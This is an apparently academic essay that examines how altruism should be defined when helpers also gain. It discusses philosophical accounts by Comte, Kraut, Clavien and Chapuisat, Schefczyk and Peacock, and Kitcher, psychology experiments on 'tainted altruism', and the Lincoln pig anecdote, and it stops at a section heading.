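# Defining altruism when helpers also benefit

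## What altruism has been taken to mean

In its most common philosophical sense, altruism is behaviour motivated by a desire to benefit someone else for that person's sake. Psychologists, economists and biologists often use the word differently, and their definitions can disagree about whether an ordinary act is altruistic. Suppose a woman gives blood to a stranger during her lunch break. She loses an hour, puts up with the needle and goes back to work pleased with herself.

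The philosopher Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, counts an act as altruistic if concern for someone else was at least one of its motives, so a blood donor qualifies if she cared about whoever would get the blood. A social-psychology entry in Encyclopedia.com's *Altruism* starts from a narrower definition, which requires that the act bring the helper no benefit and cost her something. If the good mood she gets from giving counts as a benefit, the donor fails. The entry acknowledges that nearly everyone else would fail too, and many social psychologists therefore rule out only material gains. By that standard she passes, provided the clinic did not pay her. Biologists disregard her mood and her reasons, and would call giving blood altruistic only if it lowered the number of offspring she could expect to have and raised someone else's.

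### Comte's coinage

The French philosopher Auguste Comte introduced the word *altruisme* in 1851. The historian Thomas Dixon traces it to the Italian *altrui* ("of others" or "to others") and explains that Comte meant it as the opposite of egoism. Steiner (2015), in *Comte, Altruism and the Critique of Political Economy*, writes that Comte coined the word to counter the idea, which he thought pervasive in industrial society, that human action has a selfish foundation.

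Comte took altruism to be a set of instincts. In *Positive Polity*, he divided emotional life into a personal and a social part and described the great problem of human life as subordinating the personal instincts to the social ones as far as possible. Steiner counts ten instincts in the scheme, seven egoistic and only three altruistic: attachment, veneration and kindness. Two of the egoistic instincts, the drives for domination and for approval, can be satisfied only through other people. Comte called this "an egoism of an indirect kind" because it turns other people into a means of personal gratification. A donor who gave blood to be admired would be an example. Comte also assumed that egoistic and altruistic instincts compete within the same person and that neither ever disappears.

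According to *Defining Altruism*, a University of Edinburgh master's dissertation that draws on Dixon's history, Auguste Comte, who coined the word, never formally defined it, and its meaning soon changed. The British philosopher Herbert Spencer, who did more than anyone to spread the term in English, first used it for feelings about other people, but in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he used it for actions that benefit others rather than the actor.

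People have talked past each other ever since. In Dixon's example, someone claims that true altruism does not exist, because we all know that our charity will bring us approval and pleasure. Someone else replies that of course it exists, since many people make sacrifices to do charitable work. The reply may be true, but it is about behaviour, while the claim was about motives.

### Ultimate and instrumental desires

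To define selfish motives, philosophers usually distinguish instrumental desires from ultimate ones. John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, illustrate the distinction with a man who wants an espresso. He believes the best place to get one is the espresso bar on Main Street, so he wants to go there, and he wants to catch a certain bus because he believes it will take him there. His desires to go to Main Street and to catch the bus are instrumental, meaning he has them because he thinks satisfying them will lead to something else he wants. Not every desire can be instrumental, or the chain of desires would run in a circle or go back for ever. At least one must be ultimate, a desire for something for its own sake. The desire for espresso may itself be instrumental, if the man wants it only for the pleasure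 of drinking it.

A blood donor might want to go to the clinic because she wants to give blood, and want to give blood because she believes it will help a patient recover. If she wants the patient to recover for its own sake, she has an ultimate desire for another person's good. If she wants the patient to recover only because the thought of it will make her feel good, her ultimate desire is for her own pleasure and the recovery is a means to it, though an onlooker would see no difference between the two cases.

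On what Doris and colleagues call the standard account, defenders of altruism hold that people sometimes act from an ultimate desire for another person's well-being. Psychological egoists hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested, so a single ultimate desire for another's good would refute their view. The best-known version of egoism is hedonism, which holds that people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The standard account of altruism includes no condition about what the helper gives up. A donor may also enjoy giving, as long as her enjoyment is not the only thing she ultimately wants.

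Egoism and altruism could both be false, because people may ultimately want something other than their own good or someone else's. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, pointed out that a vengeful person wants somebody else to suffer, which is a desire for neither that person's good nor the avenger's own. Doris and colleagues concede in their *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* that whether anyone ever wants another's harm for its own sake is a harder question. People may also want great works of art to survive, or want to do their duty or obey God. If any of these desires is ultimate, egoism is false, but it does not follow that altruism exists.

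A person can keep a promise from a motive that is moral but not altruistic. Kraut gives the example of someone who returns a borrowed book on time simply because he promised to. He is not trying to do the owner any good, as he would be if he gave her a book for her to enjoy. Likewise, a donor who goes to the clinic only because she told a colleague she would is acting neither egoistically nor altruistically. The philosopher Thomas Schramme, whom Doris and colleagues quote, uses "altruism" more broadly to mean the capacity to take the moral point of view in general, which would include the promise-keeper.

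Some desires are hard to classify as egoistic or altruistic. A person may want a friend's suffering to end, and may also want to be the one who ends it. The object of that second desire includes both the friend's good and the helper's own role. Doris and colleagues cite earlier work by Stich and others, which concludes from such cases that egoism and altruism are both somewhat vague. That seems right, but the vagueness matters little because many desires are clearly one or the other.

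A desire to help others can also have selfish origins. Suppose the donor's parents praised her for helping until she came to care about strangers for their own sake. On the standard account, she now has an ultimate desire for others' good, and how she acquired it doesn't matter. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think it does. On their view, as Doris and colleagues report it, a desire for another's good acquired through rewards is tainted by egoism, since the person has it only because it benefited her. Piccinini and Schulz still call the resulting behaviour "non-classically" altruistic.

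### Five concepts in use

Outside philosophy, the word "altruism" often has nothing to do with ultimate desires. In *Altruism* (2012), the philosopher Christine Clavien and the biologist Michel Chapuisat write that most definitions share the idea of one-way help. The definitions otherwise differ, and *Altruism across disciplines* (2013), by the same two writers, separates four concepts.

Psychological altruism, in their version, is action that results only from a desire to improve other people's interests and welfare. It cannot be caused even partly by a wish for pleasure, power or honour, or by a wish to avoid pain. Wanting the good outcome for others matters more than bringing it about.

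Reproductive altruism, the concept biologists use, is behaviour that raises the fitness of others and permanently lowers the organism's own. Fitness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, is an organism's expected number of offspring. The organism need not intend anything, or even have a mind. Most worker honeybees qualify because they never reproduce and spend their lives rearing the queen's offspring. The loss must be permanent because biologists measure fitness over a whole life. Clavien and Chapuisat mention male spiders that let females eat them during mating. A male that leaves more offspring this way than he would by escaping is not an altruist. Neither is a person whose generosity later brings prestige or returned favours that make up the loss in fitness.

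An organism can be an altruist in the psychological sense without being one in the biological sense, and vice versa. A mother who wants her children to flourish for their own sake is a psychological altruist, but helping them typically increases her own fitness. A bee may have no desires at all and still be a reproductive altruist.

The concept of behavioural altruism, common in experimental economics and evolutionary anthropology, covers any behaviour that benefits others at some cost to the agent, with no foreseeable compensation. In a typical experiment, people anonymously give money to strangers or pay to punish someone who has been unfair. Clavien and Chapuisat use these punishers to show that the concept implies little about motives, because most punishers seem to want the satisfaction of seeing a free-rider suffer, which looks more like revenge than kindness. Experimenters also add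 up the costs at the end of the game, so a habit of generosity that would benefit the giver over years of ordinary life can still count as altruism in the laboratory.

Who counts as an altruist depends largely on what counts as compensation. McCullough (2019), in *Behavioral Altruism is an Unhelpful Scientific Category*, complains that the behavioural definition includes anyone who has held a door for a stranger, or tipped a server in a city they would never visit again. The social-psychology entry in *Altruism* raises the opposite objection to a very similar definition, that it excludes almost everyone. Such a definition includes nearly everyone if a pleasant feeling doesn't count as a return, but hardly anyone if it does and people can foresee the feeling.

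Preference altruism is action that results from a preference for others' good, at some sacrifice to oneself, whatever the reason for the preference. Clavien and Chapuisat imagine a woman who goes without luxuries to give to charity. If she gives because she expects a "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself, or because she hopes to get into Paradise, she is still a preference altruist but not a psychological altruist.

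The philosopher Grant Ramsey found that some eminent primatologists and psychologists use a looser concept than any of these. They call behaviour altruistic if the recipient benefits, whether or not the helper bears a cost. Ramsey named this "helping altruism". In *Can altruism be unified?* (2015), he concludes that no essence unites the various concepts, though he thinks they still fit in a common framework, an "altruism space".

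| Concept | Motive required | Cost required | Absence of return required | Currency of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism on the standard account | An ultimate desire for another's good | No | No | None |
| Psychological altruism in Clavien and Chapuisat's sense | Only other-directed motives | No | No, but the hope of a return must play no part | None |
| Reproductive altruism | None | Yes | Yes, over the actor's lifetime | Fitness |
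| Behavioural altruism | None | Yes | Yes, if the return is foreseeable | Any; usually money or goods in experiments |
| Preference altruism | A preference for others' good, whatever its source | Yes | No | Any; often money in experiments |
| Helping altruism | None stated | No | No | None |

The table shows a small inconsistency in Clavien and Chapuisat's scheme. They describe psychological altruism as a special case of preference altruism, but their definition of preference altruism requires a cost and their definition of psychological altruism does not. Someone who gives a lost tourist directions purely for the tourist's sake, and loses nothing by it, meets the psychological definition but not the preference one.

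Writers can easily switch between the concepts without noticing. Clavien and Chapuisat quote a paper in which the economists Fehr and Fischbacher explicitly choose a behavioural definition over a psychological one. On the same page, Fehr and Fischbacher write about their subjects' "altruistic motives", although an experiment in which people give money away does not by itself show why they do it.

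### "Only" and "at least in part"

Writers who define altruism by motive disagree about how much of the motive must be other-directed. Clavien and Chapuisat require a psychologically altruistic act to result *only* from other-directed motives. Kraut requires an altruistic act to be motivated *at least in part* by concern for others, and reserves "pure altruism" for acts with no self-interested motive.

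Three blood donors illustrate how the pleasure of helping can relate to a person's motives. Anna wants patients to have the blood they need. She knows that she will enjoy giving it, but the enjoyment is no part of her reason for going, and she would go even if she expected to feel nothing. Her pleasure is a foreseen benefit, a gain she expects but does not act to get. Ben wants patients to have the blood and also wants the warm glow of giving, and both desires contribute to his decision to go. Clara wants the glow, and cares about the patients only because helping them is how she gets it.

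Anna is an altruist under both definitions, and Clara is under neither. Ben is an altruist under Kraut's definition but not under Clavien and Chapuisat's. All three could count as preference altruists, since each gives up an hour and has a preference for helping, though Clara's has a selfish source. An experimenter who recorded only their behavior could not tell them apart.

Much of the later disagreement about whether altruism exists depends on whether acts like Ben's count as altruistic. If a single self-interested motive disqualifies an act, then evidence that people want the pleasure of giving counts heavily against altruism. On Kraut's definition, the same evidence shows only that motives are mixed. It is also much harder to show that an act meets the stricter definition. Clavien and Chapuisat suspect that the dispute over psychological altruism may never end, because it is so difficult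 to show that no self-directed motive, perhaps an unconscious one, was involved. Someone who accepts Kraut's definition doesn't have to rule out every selfish motive, but still has to answer the egoist's objection that Ben's concern for patients is ultimately instrumental.

Scholars are just as divided over whether altruism requires a cost to the helper. *Defining Altruism* reviews 30 meanings of the word in academic books published between 1939 and 2021, leaving out books on biological altruism. Twelve require a cost or a risk to the helper, three require only that the helper get no benefit, nine require neither, and the rest leave the question open. Definitions that require a cost or risk also tend to require that the recipient actually benefit, as do ten of the eleven that take a position on the matter. Of the eleven that take a position but require no cost, eight require only the intention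 to benefit. The sample is small and mostly American, but the pattern makes sense, because some writers define altruism by an act's effects on each party and others by what the agent intended.

This leaves two requirements to test: that an altruistic helper must give something up, and that the motive must be wholly other-directed. They are independent, since Clara gives up as much as Anna without sharing her motive, and the person who directs the tourist has that motive but gives up nothing. Kraut allows both a strong sense of the word, for acts that the agent expects to lose by, and a weak sense that requires no loss. Everyday speech does not settle the question. Clavien and Chapuisat describe ordinary altruism as a sacrifice of personal interest with no expectation of reward, but observe that common usage leaves open what "personal interest" includes. We can still reject a requirement if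 clear cases of altruism do not meet it.

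## A spare ticket and a careful driver

A man with a theatre ticket falls ill and rings the box office so that someone else can have the seat. Richard Kraut uses this case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to distinguish pure altruism from self-sacrifice. The man's altruism is pure because he acts only for the sake of whoever will see the play, but he gives up nothing because he could no longer use the ticket. If Kraut has described the case correctly, altruism doesn't require self-sacrifice.

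### Does altruism need a cost?

A defender of the cost requirement could reply that the phone call is a cost, since the man is ill, has to find the number and may have to wait on hold. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010) explain in *Altruism as a Thick Concept* that the behavioural definition used in economics counts opportunity costs, so an act is costly if the agent would have done better for himself by doing something else. By that measure the call is costly because the man gives up a few minutes' rest to make it.

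But the example can be changed to remove those minutes. Suppose the box office rings him to ask whether he is coming. Answering "No, give the seat to someone in the queue" is no more trouble than answering "No, leave it empty", and he gives the first answer because he would like someone to enjoy the play. His concern for the stranger is the same whoever made the call. Besides, if a few minutes on the phone were enough to meet the requirement, it would exclude almost nothing, since nearly everything people do takes time that they could have spent better. The example does depend on the ticket being worthless to him, because if he could have had a refund, giving the seat away would have cost him the ticket price.

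Schefczyk and Peacock's own definition still requires the agent to expect a net loss. The agent must also aim to benefit someone at his own expense and have good reason to believe that the act will benefit them. The loss only has to be reasonably expected because someone might pull a person out of a burning house and then, to her surprise, receive a reward that more than makes up for the risk. Her act is still altruistic after she receives the reward. The definition includes her, but it excludes the man with the ticket, who expects to lose nothing. Schefczyk and Peacock want a definition that fits our considered judgements about particular cases, and theirs does not seem to fit our judgement about him.

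The cost requirement probably appeals to people largely because a helper's sacrifice is good evidence of motive. If someone spends a week's wages on a stranger and gets nothing back, we can rule out many selfish explanations that a free favour would leave open. This gives experimenters a reason to look for costly acts, but it doesn't show that the free favour wasn't altruistic.

Bearing a cost isn't sufficient for altruism either. A man might spend £20,000 on lawyers to win a strip of land worth £2,000 out of spite, just to keep it from his neighbour. Requiring that the act also benefit somebody would exclude him, but a spiteful act can benefit somebody too. A woman who cares nothing for animals might give her savings to an animal shelter because her brother would otherwise inherit them.

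Some acts leave the agent worse off and benefit others, without malice, but are still not altruistic. Schefczyk and Peacock mention a person who leaves a cherished book on a bus, where someone else finds it and enjoys reading it. They also describe a woman who buys lottery tickets because she wants the prize, though she knows that she will almost certainly lose her money and that the proceeds go to charity. If she wanted to help the charity, she could have given it the money directly.

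Paying a debt is a harder case, because the debtor had the use of the money earlier and may not lose overall. Schefczyk and Peacock's example of a contract avoids this problem. Someone signs a contract that he expects to profit from, but circumstances change so that he will lose by carrying it out. He could break it and get away with it, but he keeps his word, and the other party benefits at his expense. Schefczyk and Peacock think calling this altruism would conflict with standard usage, and that seems right if he acted only because he had promised.

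Kraut describes a more personal kind of repayment. A woman was extraordinarily kind to a boy, and years later he can help her out of a difficulty. If he helps only because he feels he owes it to her, he is repaying a debt. If he also cares about her, his help is altruistic, even though their shared past explains why he is helping her rather than a stranger in equal need.

### One act, two motives

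Kraut's other example is a woman who drives extra cautiously because children are playing nearby. She cares about the children and doesn't want to hurt them. She also wants, for her own sake, to avoid the punishment she could face for reckless driving if she hit one. Kraut considers her caution both altruistic and self-interested because it comes from two motives, though no single motive can be both.

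The driver is only taking care not to make the children worse off, so a definition of altruism has to cover avoiding harm as well as benefiting others. If she has plenty of time, she loses nothing by slowing down and is a second counterexample to the cost requirement.

If altruism requires pure motives, her caution is not altruistic, because fear of punishment is one of her motives. Suppose drivers in a country with no law against reckless driving slow down near children purely out of concern for them. Parliament then passes such a law, and the drivers begin to think about the penalty too. Oddly, by this definition their driving is no longer altruistic, even though they care about the children as much as before.

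Someone who favours purity might accept this and say that the drivers' *concern* is still altruistic, while the act as a whole is mixed. Then there is little left to disagree about except whether to apply the word "altruistic" to the concern or the act. It seems clearer to classify motives first and then describe an act by the motives behind it, as Kraut does when he defines pure altruism. But he blurs this slightly by adding that purely altruistic behaviour "involves no gain for oneself". If the theatre unexpectedly sent the sick man a voucher to thank him, he would gain, but his motive would be just as pure.

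Kraut calls an act altruistic in the weak sense if at least part of the agent's motive is that it benefits someone else or will not injure anyone else. He calls it altruistic in the strong sense if the agent does it even though he perceives that it involves some loss of his own well-being. Read literally, the strong sense would include the spiteful litigant, who also knows that his act leaves him worse off. Kraut presumably means the strong sense to apply only to acts that are also altruistic in the weak sense. What counts as a loss of well-being depends on one's theory of well-being.

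Kraut introduces the two senses to solve a puzzle about a man who lives by the rule "I shall never do anything unless doing so is best for me". Suppose such a man, David, works in a hospital garden on Saturdays because the exercise and company are better for him than anything else he could do then, and also because he likes the patients to have flowers. His gardening is altruistic in the weak sense, and the same could be true of everything he does. Yet it would be misleading to call David an altruistic person.

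Whether someone is an altruistic person depends on what he would do when his own interests conflict with other people's, and David always puts himself first when they do. Nobody could find this out by watching him on Saturdays, when his interests and the patients' happen to coincide. Kraut points out that, according to common-sense morality, people should sometimes accept less than the best for themselves so that others can have a fair share. David never will, so he never acts altruistically in the strong sense.

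The David example has a difficulty that Kraut does not raise. David's rule already requires him to take the option that is best for him, so his concern for the patients could change what he does only when two options are equally good for him. In every other case, we have to suppose that the patients' good moves him to do something he would have done anyway. That may be possible, since a person can eat a meal both because he is hungry and because his host would be hurt if he refused. But then the verdict on David's acts depends on how we judge acts for which self-interest alone would have been enough.

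One of the weaker forms of psychological egoism that Kraut distinguishes amounts to the claim that everyone is like David. It allows that people sometimes act for others' sake, but not when they expect to end up worse off. Someone who holds this view can believe in altruism in the weak sense.

### Telling which motive did the work

Schefczyk and Peacock discuss a blood donor who wants to help whoever receives her blood and would also like to know if the clinic's screening finds a disease. One test of her motive is whether she would still have given blood if the clinic didn't tell donors their results. If so, her wish to help was enough by itself.

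We can also ask whether she would have taken the gain without helping. Suppose her doctor offers her the same test that morning, free. We learn very little if she accepts, since a person who cares about patients may also want to know about her own health. We need to know whether she still goes to the clinic afterwards. If she goes home instead, her concern for the patients was not enough to get her there. To find out whether the test would have been enough, we would have to ask whether she would have gone if nobody could use her blood.

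Schefczyk and Peacock propose two conditions for judging whether an act with several goals is altruistic. Under their *simple sufficiency condition*, the act is altruistic if the goal of helping would have been enough to motivate it. Their *strong sufficiency condition* adds that the self-regarding goal would not have been enough. They prefer the simple condition. They argue that when the wish to help is present and sufficient, having another sufficient reason shouldn't count against the agent.

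Both conditions exclude people who need both concern for someone else and some benefit to themselves before they will help. Schefczyk and Peacock imagine that a friend abroad asks you for help in a delicate family affair. You would have to take a week off work and get drawn into the quarrel, so you decide it is too much. Then you realize that you would improve your negotiating skills, meet interesting people and see a country you have never visited. You would not have gone for those reasons alone, but added to your wish to help, they persuade you to go. Schefczyk and Peacock count the trip as altruistic, but less so the larger the "self-regarding top-up" you needed. You must still expect to lose more than you gain, leaving aside the pleasure of helping.

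If we apply the conditions to Kraut's driver, and suppose that slowing down costs her something, there are four possibilities.

| Would concern for the children have been enough? | Would fear of punishment have been enough? | Simple sufficiency | Strong sufficiency | Schefczyk and Peacock's final definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Met | Met | Altruistic |
| Yes | Yes | Met | Not met | Altruistic |
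| No | No, but the two together were | Not met | Not met | Altruistic to a lower degree |
| No | Yes | Not met | Not met | Not altruistic |

In Kraut's weak sense, all four drivers could be acting altruistically, provided that concern for the children was one of the motives they acted on. The disagreement is about the driver who would have driven carefully out of fear alone but not out of concern alone. Schefczyk and Peacock deny that she acts altruistically, but Kraut need not.

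Asking what would have happened otherwise is least helpful for the driver whose fear and concern were each enough to make her slow down. If she had lacked either motive, she would still have slowed down because of the other. If a motive contributes only when the act would not have happened without it, then neither motive contributed. That can't be right, because she slowed down for some reason. So it is a mistake to require that her concern made a difference. Schefczyk and Peacock avoid this mistake by asking whether each motive would have been enough.

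But their condition has a different weakness. A motive can be strong enough to produce an act and still play no part in it. Suppose the driver brakes because she sees a police car, and notices the children only afterwards. If the police car hadn't been there, she would have seen the children a second later and braked for them. To know whether her act was altruistic, we need to know what she was responding to, and what she would have done in other circumstances is only evidence of that. Other details might be evidence too, such as whether she was watching the pavement or the speedometer, and whether she slowed to well below the limit or just to it.

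Philip Kitcher's definition focuses on how the desire arose. In *Varieties of Altruism* (2010), he starts from the rough idea that psychological altruists have other-directed desires, emotions or intentions. On his refined definition, an altruist's desires change because his action will affect someone else, and not because he calculates that he will benefit later. To apply this, we compare what a person wants with what he would have wanted if nobody else had been affected. If no one else could have used the ticket, the sick man would not have wanted to ring the theatre. He wants to ring because someone might enjoy the play, and he expects nothing from it later, so he is an altruist.

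Kitcher's definition works well for the driver who brakes for the police car, because her desire to slow down arose from the thought of a penalty, whatever she would have wanted a second later. It is less clear how the definition applies to a driver who sees the children and thinks of their safety and the penalty at the same time. The children's presence did change what she wanted, since she would have driven faster on an empty road, but the change came partly from a calculation of advantage. If any such calculation disqualifies her, the definition amounts to a purity requirement. If it is enough that her desire would have shifted without the calculation, the definition gives much the same results as simple sufficiency. On logical grounds, it seems best to me to apply the definition to each motive separately, which leads back to Kraut's verdict that she acted from two motives, one of them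 altruistic.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doris and colleagues list Kitcher's definition among the versions of the standard account. They add in their notes to the entry that the differences diminish once one considers Kitcher's commentary and conditions.

### Altruism as a term of praise

So far, whether the driver's act is altruistic has depended on her motives. Schefczyk and Peacock argue that this leaves something out, because calling people altruistic usually also expresses approval. They describe "altruism" as a *thick concept*, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates. The usual example is "cruelty", which describes a kind of treatment and condemns whoever is responsible for it. If someone used the word "altruist" for a man who helped Nazi war criminals escape, we would often take the speaker to think that such help was morally acceptable.

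Schefczyk and Peacock consider three ways of adding approval to the definition. The first requires an altruistic act to be morally permissible. They reject it because the man who kept his contract at a loss would then count as altruistic. The second requires the act to be praiseworthy and beyond the call of duty. They reject this because of cases like a father on a sinking ship who could give his life to save either his own child or five unrelated children. Morality can't demand either sacrifice of him, but many people would not praise him for letting his own child die. Schefczyk and Peacock don't want his sacrifice for the five to stop being altruistic merely because he could have saved his child. The third, which they accept, requires the act to be permissible but not obligatory.

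The best objection is that a person can act from concern for someone else and still deserve no praise. Kraut gives the case of someone who wrongly believes she is doing another person good. We may admire something in her motive and still judge that she should not have acted as she did. In a related objection that Schefczyk and Peacock consider, a father dies saving his own child when he could have saved five others. An act utilitarian, who thinks the right act is always the one with the best overall results, believes the father acted wrongly but can plausibly insist that he acted altruistically.

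They reply that the utilitarian is then using "altruistic" in a purely descriptive sense, while their definition concerns the ethical sense. This saves the definition, but only by conceding that people can use the word competently without approving of the act. It is then simpler to suppose that the word has one descriptive meaning, and that people often use it to convey approval because concern for others is usually good. The same account explains the remark about the Nazis' helper. It sounds like approval, but a speaker can add "and what he did was terrible" without contradicting himself.

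The "not obligatory" condition also gives the wrong result for Kraut's driver. Taking care not to run over children is a duty, so on this definition her caution could never be altruistic in the ethical sense, however much she loved them. The contract case doesn't require such a strong condition, because a man who keeps a contract only because he gave his word isn't trying to do the other party good. He already fails the requirement that the agent aim to benefit someone. If he kept the contract because the other party would otherwise be ruined, it would be natural to call him altruistic, even though he had a duty to keep it.

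There may be another reason why altruism seems to go beyond duty. In four studies, Anderson (2024), *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required*, found that when moral behaviour is praised, people infer that it is less common and less required. If calling an act altruistic often praises it, listeners will tend to assume that the act was optional, even if that isn't part of the word's meaning.

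### How people judge helpers who gain

Psychologists have asked what ordinary people think of helpers who also benefit. In *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014), 162 adults read about a man who volunteered for several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. Readers rated the man at the shelter as less moral, with an average of 4.75 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.62 for the man at the coffee shop, even though his volunteering also helped the homeless.

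Newman and Cain call this the tainted-altruism effect. Another group read both stories and rated the two men about equally moral, at 5.11 and 5.33. This group also rated the shelter work as clearly more beneficial, at 6.46 against 4.90, while people who had read only one story did not.

Another experiment, with 93 people, suggests that the effect could cost charities money. Participants imagined choosing between a promoter who charged a flat $10,000 and one who took 5% of what he raised but often raised more. Those who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470 in extra funds before they would hire the promoter who took a percentage, compared with $59,090 for those who imagined running a corporation.

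Newman and Cain think that when a man helps for selfish reasons, observers imagine him helping unselfishly, and he comes off badly by comparison. When he is merely selfish, they think, it doesn't occur to observers that he could have helped. To test this, they had 145 people read about a shop owner who spent millions on either a charitable donation or advertising, in both cases to win customers. He scored 5.70 for the donation and 6.34 for the advertising, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the text reminded readers that he could have spent the money the other way, the order reversed, with 6.53 for the donation and 5.49 for the advertising.

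Their last experiment used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease. Among 206 participants, those who read only about the donation rated the company's morality at 7.12. The rating fell to 5.93 among those who also read that Gap kept the other half, close to the 5.86 from people who had heard nothing of the campaign. Mentioning the profit cancelled the moral credit for giving but did not push the rating below that baseline. A reminder that Gap need not have given anything brought the rating back up to 6.91.

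Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the shop-owner and fundraising experiments with 501 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. The donation scored 5.28 and the advertising 6.76, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations, which was larger than in the original. The reminder again reversed the order, to 6.56 for the donation and 5.58 for the advertising. These results support both the effect and its dependence on what the reader has in mind.

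These are mainly ratings of how moral or likeable the helper is. Carlson and Zaki asked about altruism directly. In *Good deeds gone bad* (2018), their participants read short descriptions of good deeds, such as a woman called Jane giving blood. Some read that Jane gave blood *in order to* get a gift card, impress her friends or feel good, and others that she got these things *as a result*. The first study had 287 participants. The second had 406, who rated the deeds from −5 for "extremely selfish" to +5 for "extremely altruistic", and it produced these averages:

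| What Jane and the others got | As a side effect | As the motive |
|---|---|---|
| A material benefit | 2.66 | −0.96 |
| A social benefit, such as praise | 2.65 | −0.48 |
| A good feeling | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Only the good of helping others | 3.25 | 3.80 |

People who read about the good deed alone, with no benefit mentioned, rated it 3.27, so they seem to assume that helpers are altruistic until they hear otherwise. Helping for a gift card or for admiration was rated less altruistic than neutral acts such as going to the cinema, which a separate group rated 0.32 on average. When helpers got the same things as a side effect, ratings fell only a little and stayed well on the altruistic side. A good feeling didn't lower ratings as a side effect and lowered them only a little as a motive, though that drop was larger in the first study, from 3.25 to 2.23.

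Harrell and Traeger (2026) found the same main pattern in *Replication and extension of Carlson and Zaki (2018)*. According to their summary in a catalogue of replications, FORRT's *Good deeds gone bad*, people again saw those who help out of self-interest as less altruistic than those who do not help at all.

When people rate a donor who wants a gift card as less altruistic than a cinemagoer, they are probably marking her down for something else. *Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) proposes that people reserve praise, trust and status for those who make a sacrifice to help others, and treat anyone who seems to claim these rewards without making one as a cheat. Hafenbrädl repeated the shelter and coffee-shop experiment with 798 Americans and found a similar gap, with ratings of 4.63 for the shelter and 5.33 for the coffee shop. In two new versions of the story, the man's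 motive is just as selfish but he no longer pretends otherwise, and tells the woman at his interview that he is only there because he wants to date her. The gap then disappeared, with ratings of 5.07 for the shelter and 5.09 for the coffee shop.

Hafenbrädl also tested the idea without a confession. In one experiment, 601 people read about a resort owner who cared only about making money. They rated his morality 6.53 if he cleaned up a beach and advertised it, 6.98 if he cleaned it up and kept quiet, and 7.15 if he renovated the kitchen and pool area instead. They also found the owner who advertised much more deceptive than the one who kept quiet. In an earlier version with 215 people, keeping quiet also helped the owner's rating, but even the advertised clean-up scored above the neutral alternative, building a road, until Hafenbrädl adjusted for how beneficial people thought each project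 was.

Morally disapproving of an act is therefore different from judging that it isn't altruistic, even if the two often go together. In Hafenbrädl's shelter experiment, the effect of the confession remained when he controlled for how altruistic or selfish people thought the man's behaviour was. This makes it harder to base a definition of altruism on people's moral ratings.

None of these experiments directly tests a case like Kraut's driver. Hafenbrädl's volunteer helps only because he wants a date, and Carlson and Zaki's Jane gives blood to get a gift card, with no mention of any concern for patients. Both resemble Clara, the donor who cares about patients only as a means to her own glow, more than Ben, who wants both to help and to enjoy it. Carlson and Zaki's scale also runs from selfish to altruistic, so participants could not say that an act was both. In their first study, they asked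 about altruism and selfishness separately, and the two ratings had a correlation of −0.44, so participants did not treat them as exact opposites.

The results are still evidence about the ordinary meaning of "altruism", because that meaning depends on how people use the word. People readily call a deed altruistic when the helper gets praise or a gift card as a side effect, which counts against the idea that any gain to the helper rules out altruism. The results also show that people care a great deal about why the helper acted. A definition that ignored motives, or that excluded every donor who felt happy after giving, would poorly describe what most English speakers mean.

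But the best definition need not match all of these judgements. People rated the man at the shelter lower than the man at the coffee shop when they read only one story, and about the same when they read both. They reversed their view of the shop owner after a single reminder. Whether an act was altruistic can't depend on what an observer has just read about it, so a definition has to reject at least some of these responses. Schefczyk and Peacock quote John Stuart Mill's advice to define common words with "the least possible violence to usage", and reply that usage has never fully settled the meaning of "altruism". They move back and forth between definitions and judgements about cases, using each to correct the other. Applied to their own definition, that method supports dropping the expected cost, because the sick man's concern for the next theatregoer remains however we try to make the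 phone call matter.

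## Lincoln and the pigs

Kraut's careful driver acts from two motives only if her concern for the children is a motive in its own right. Psychological egoists say she wants the children to be safe only because she wants something for herself, such as freedom from guilt. They say the same of everyone who helps others. Philosophers often illustrate this view with a story about Abraham Lincoln.

While travelling by coach, Lincoln argued to a fellow passenger that people do good only out of selfishness. As they crossed a bridge over a slough, they saw a sow making a terrible noise because her pigs were stuck in the mud. Lincoln asked the driver to stop, ran back and lifted the pigs onto the bank. When the passenger asked where selfishness came into that, Lincoln answered that it was "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying.

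The story is poorly attested. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, warns that it may be apocryphal. He took it from a 1928 ethics textbook by F. C. Sharp, who took it from the Springfield Monitor, a newspaper. The Te Aroha News, a New Zealand paper, had already reprinted the Monitor's story in February 1898 as *Lincoln's "Enlightened Self-Interest"*. In this printing the passenger is E. D. Baker, who later died fighting for the Union at Ball's Bluff. By 1898 both men had been dead for more than thirty years, and the article gives no hint of who passed the story on.

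A rival version comes from a collection of Lincoln anecdotes by J. B. McClure. Lockmiller and Norton (2014) reproduce it in *An "out-of-character" moment for Lincoln?*, a discussion on a Lincoln history forum, though Norton says he has no idea whether it is true. In this version, Lincoln is riding alone in new clothes when he sees a single pig struggling in the mud. He rides on for two miles, can't stop thinking about the animal, turns back and ruins the clothes rescuing it. When he examines his motive afterwards, it first seems to him pure benevolence, but he decides it was selfishness because he went back to "take a pain out of his mind".

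A third anecdote in the same discussion at least has a named witness, Lincoln's friend Joshua Speed. Lincoln fell behind his companions to return two young birds to their nest, and told them he could not have slept otherwise. He didn't call this selfish, and most people who say such things only mean that something matters a lot to them. Lincoln may well have made a habit of rescuing animals. There is little reason to trust the remark about selfishness, but the philosophical problem is the same whoever made it.

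### Three kinds of egoism

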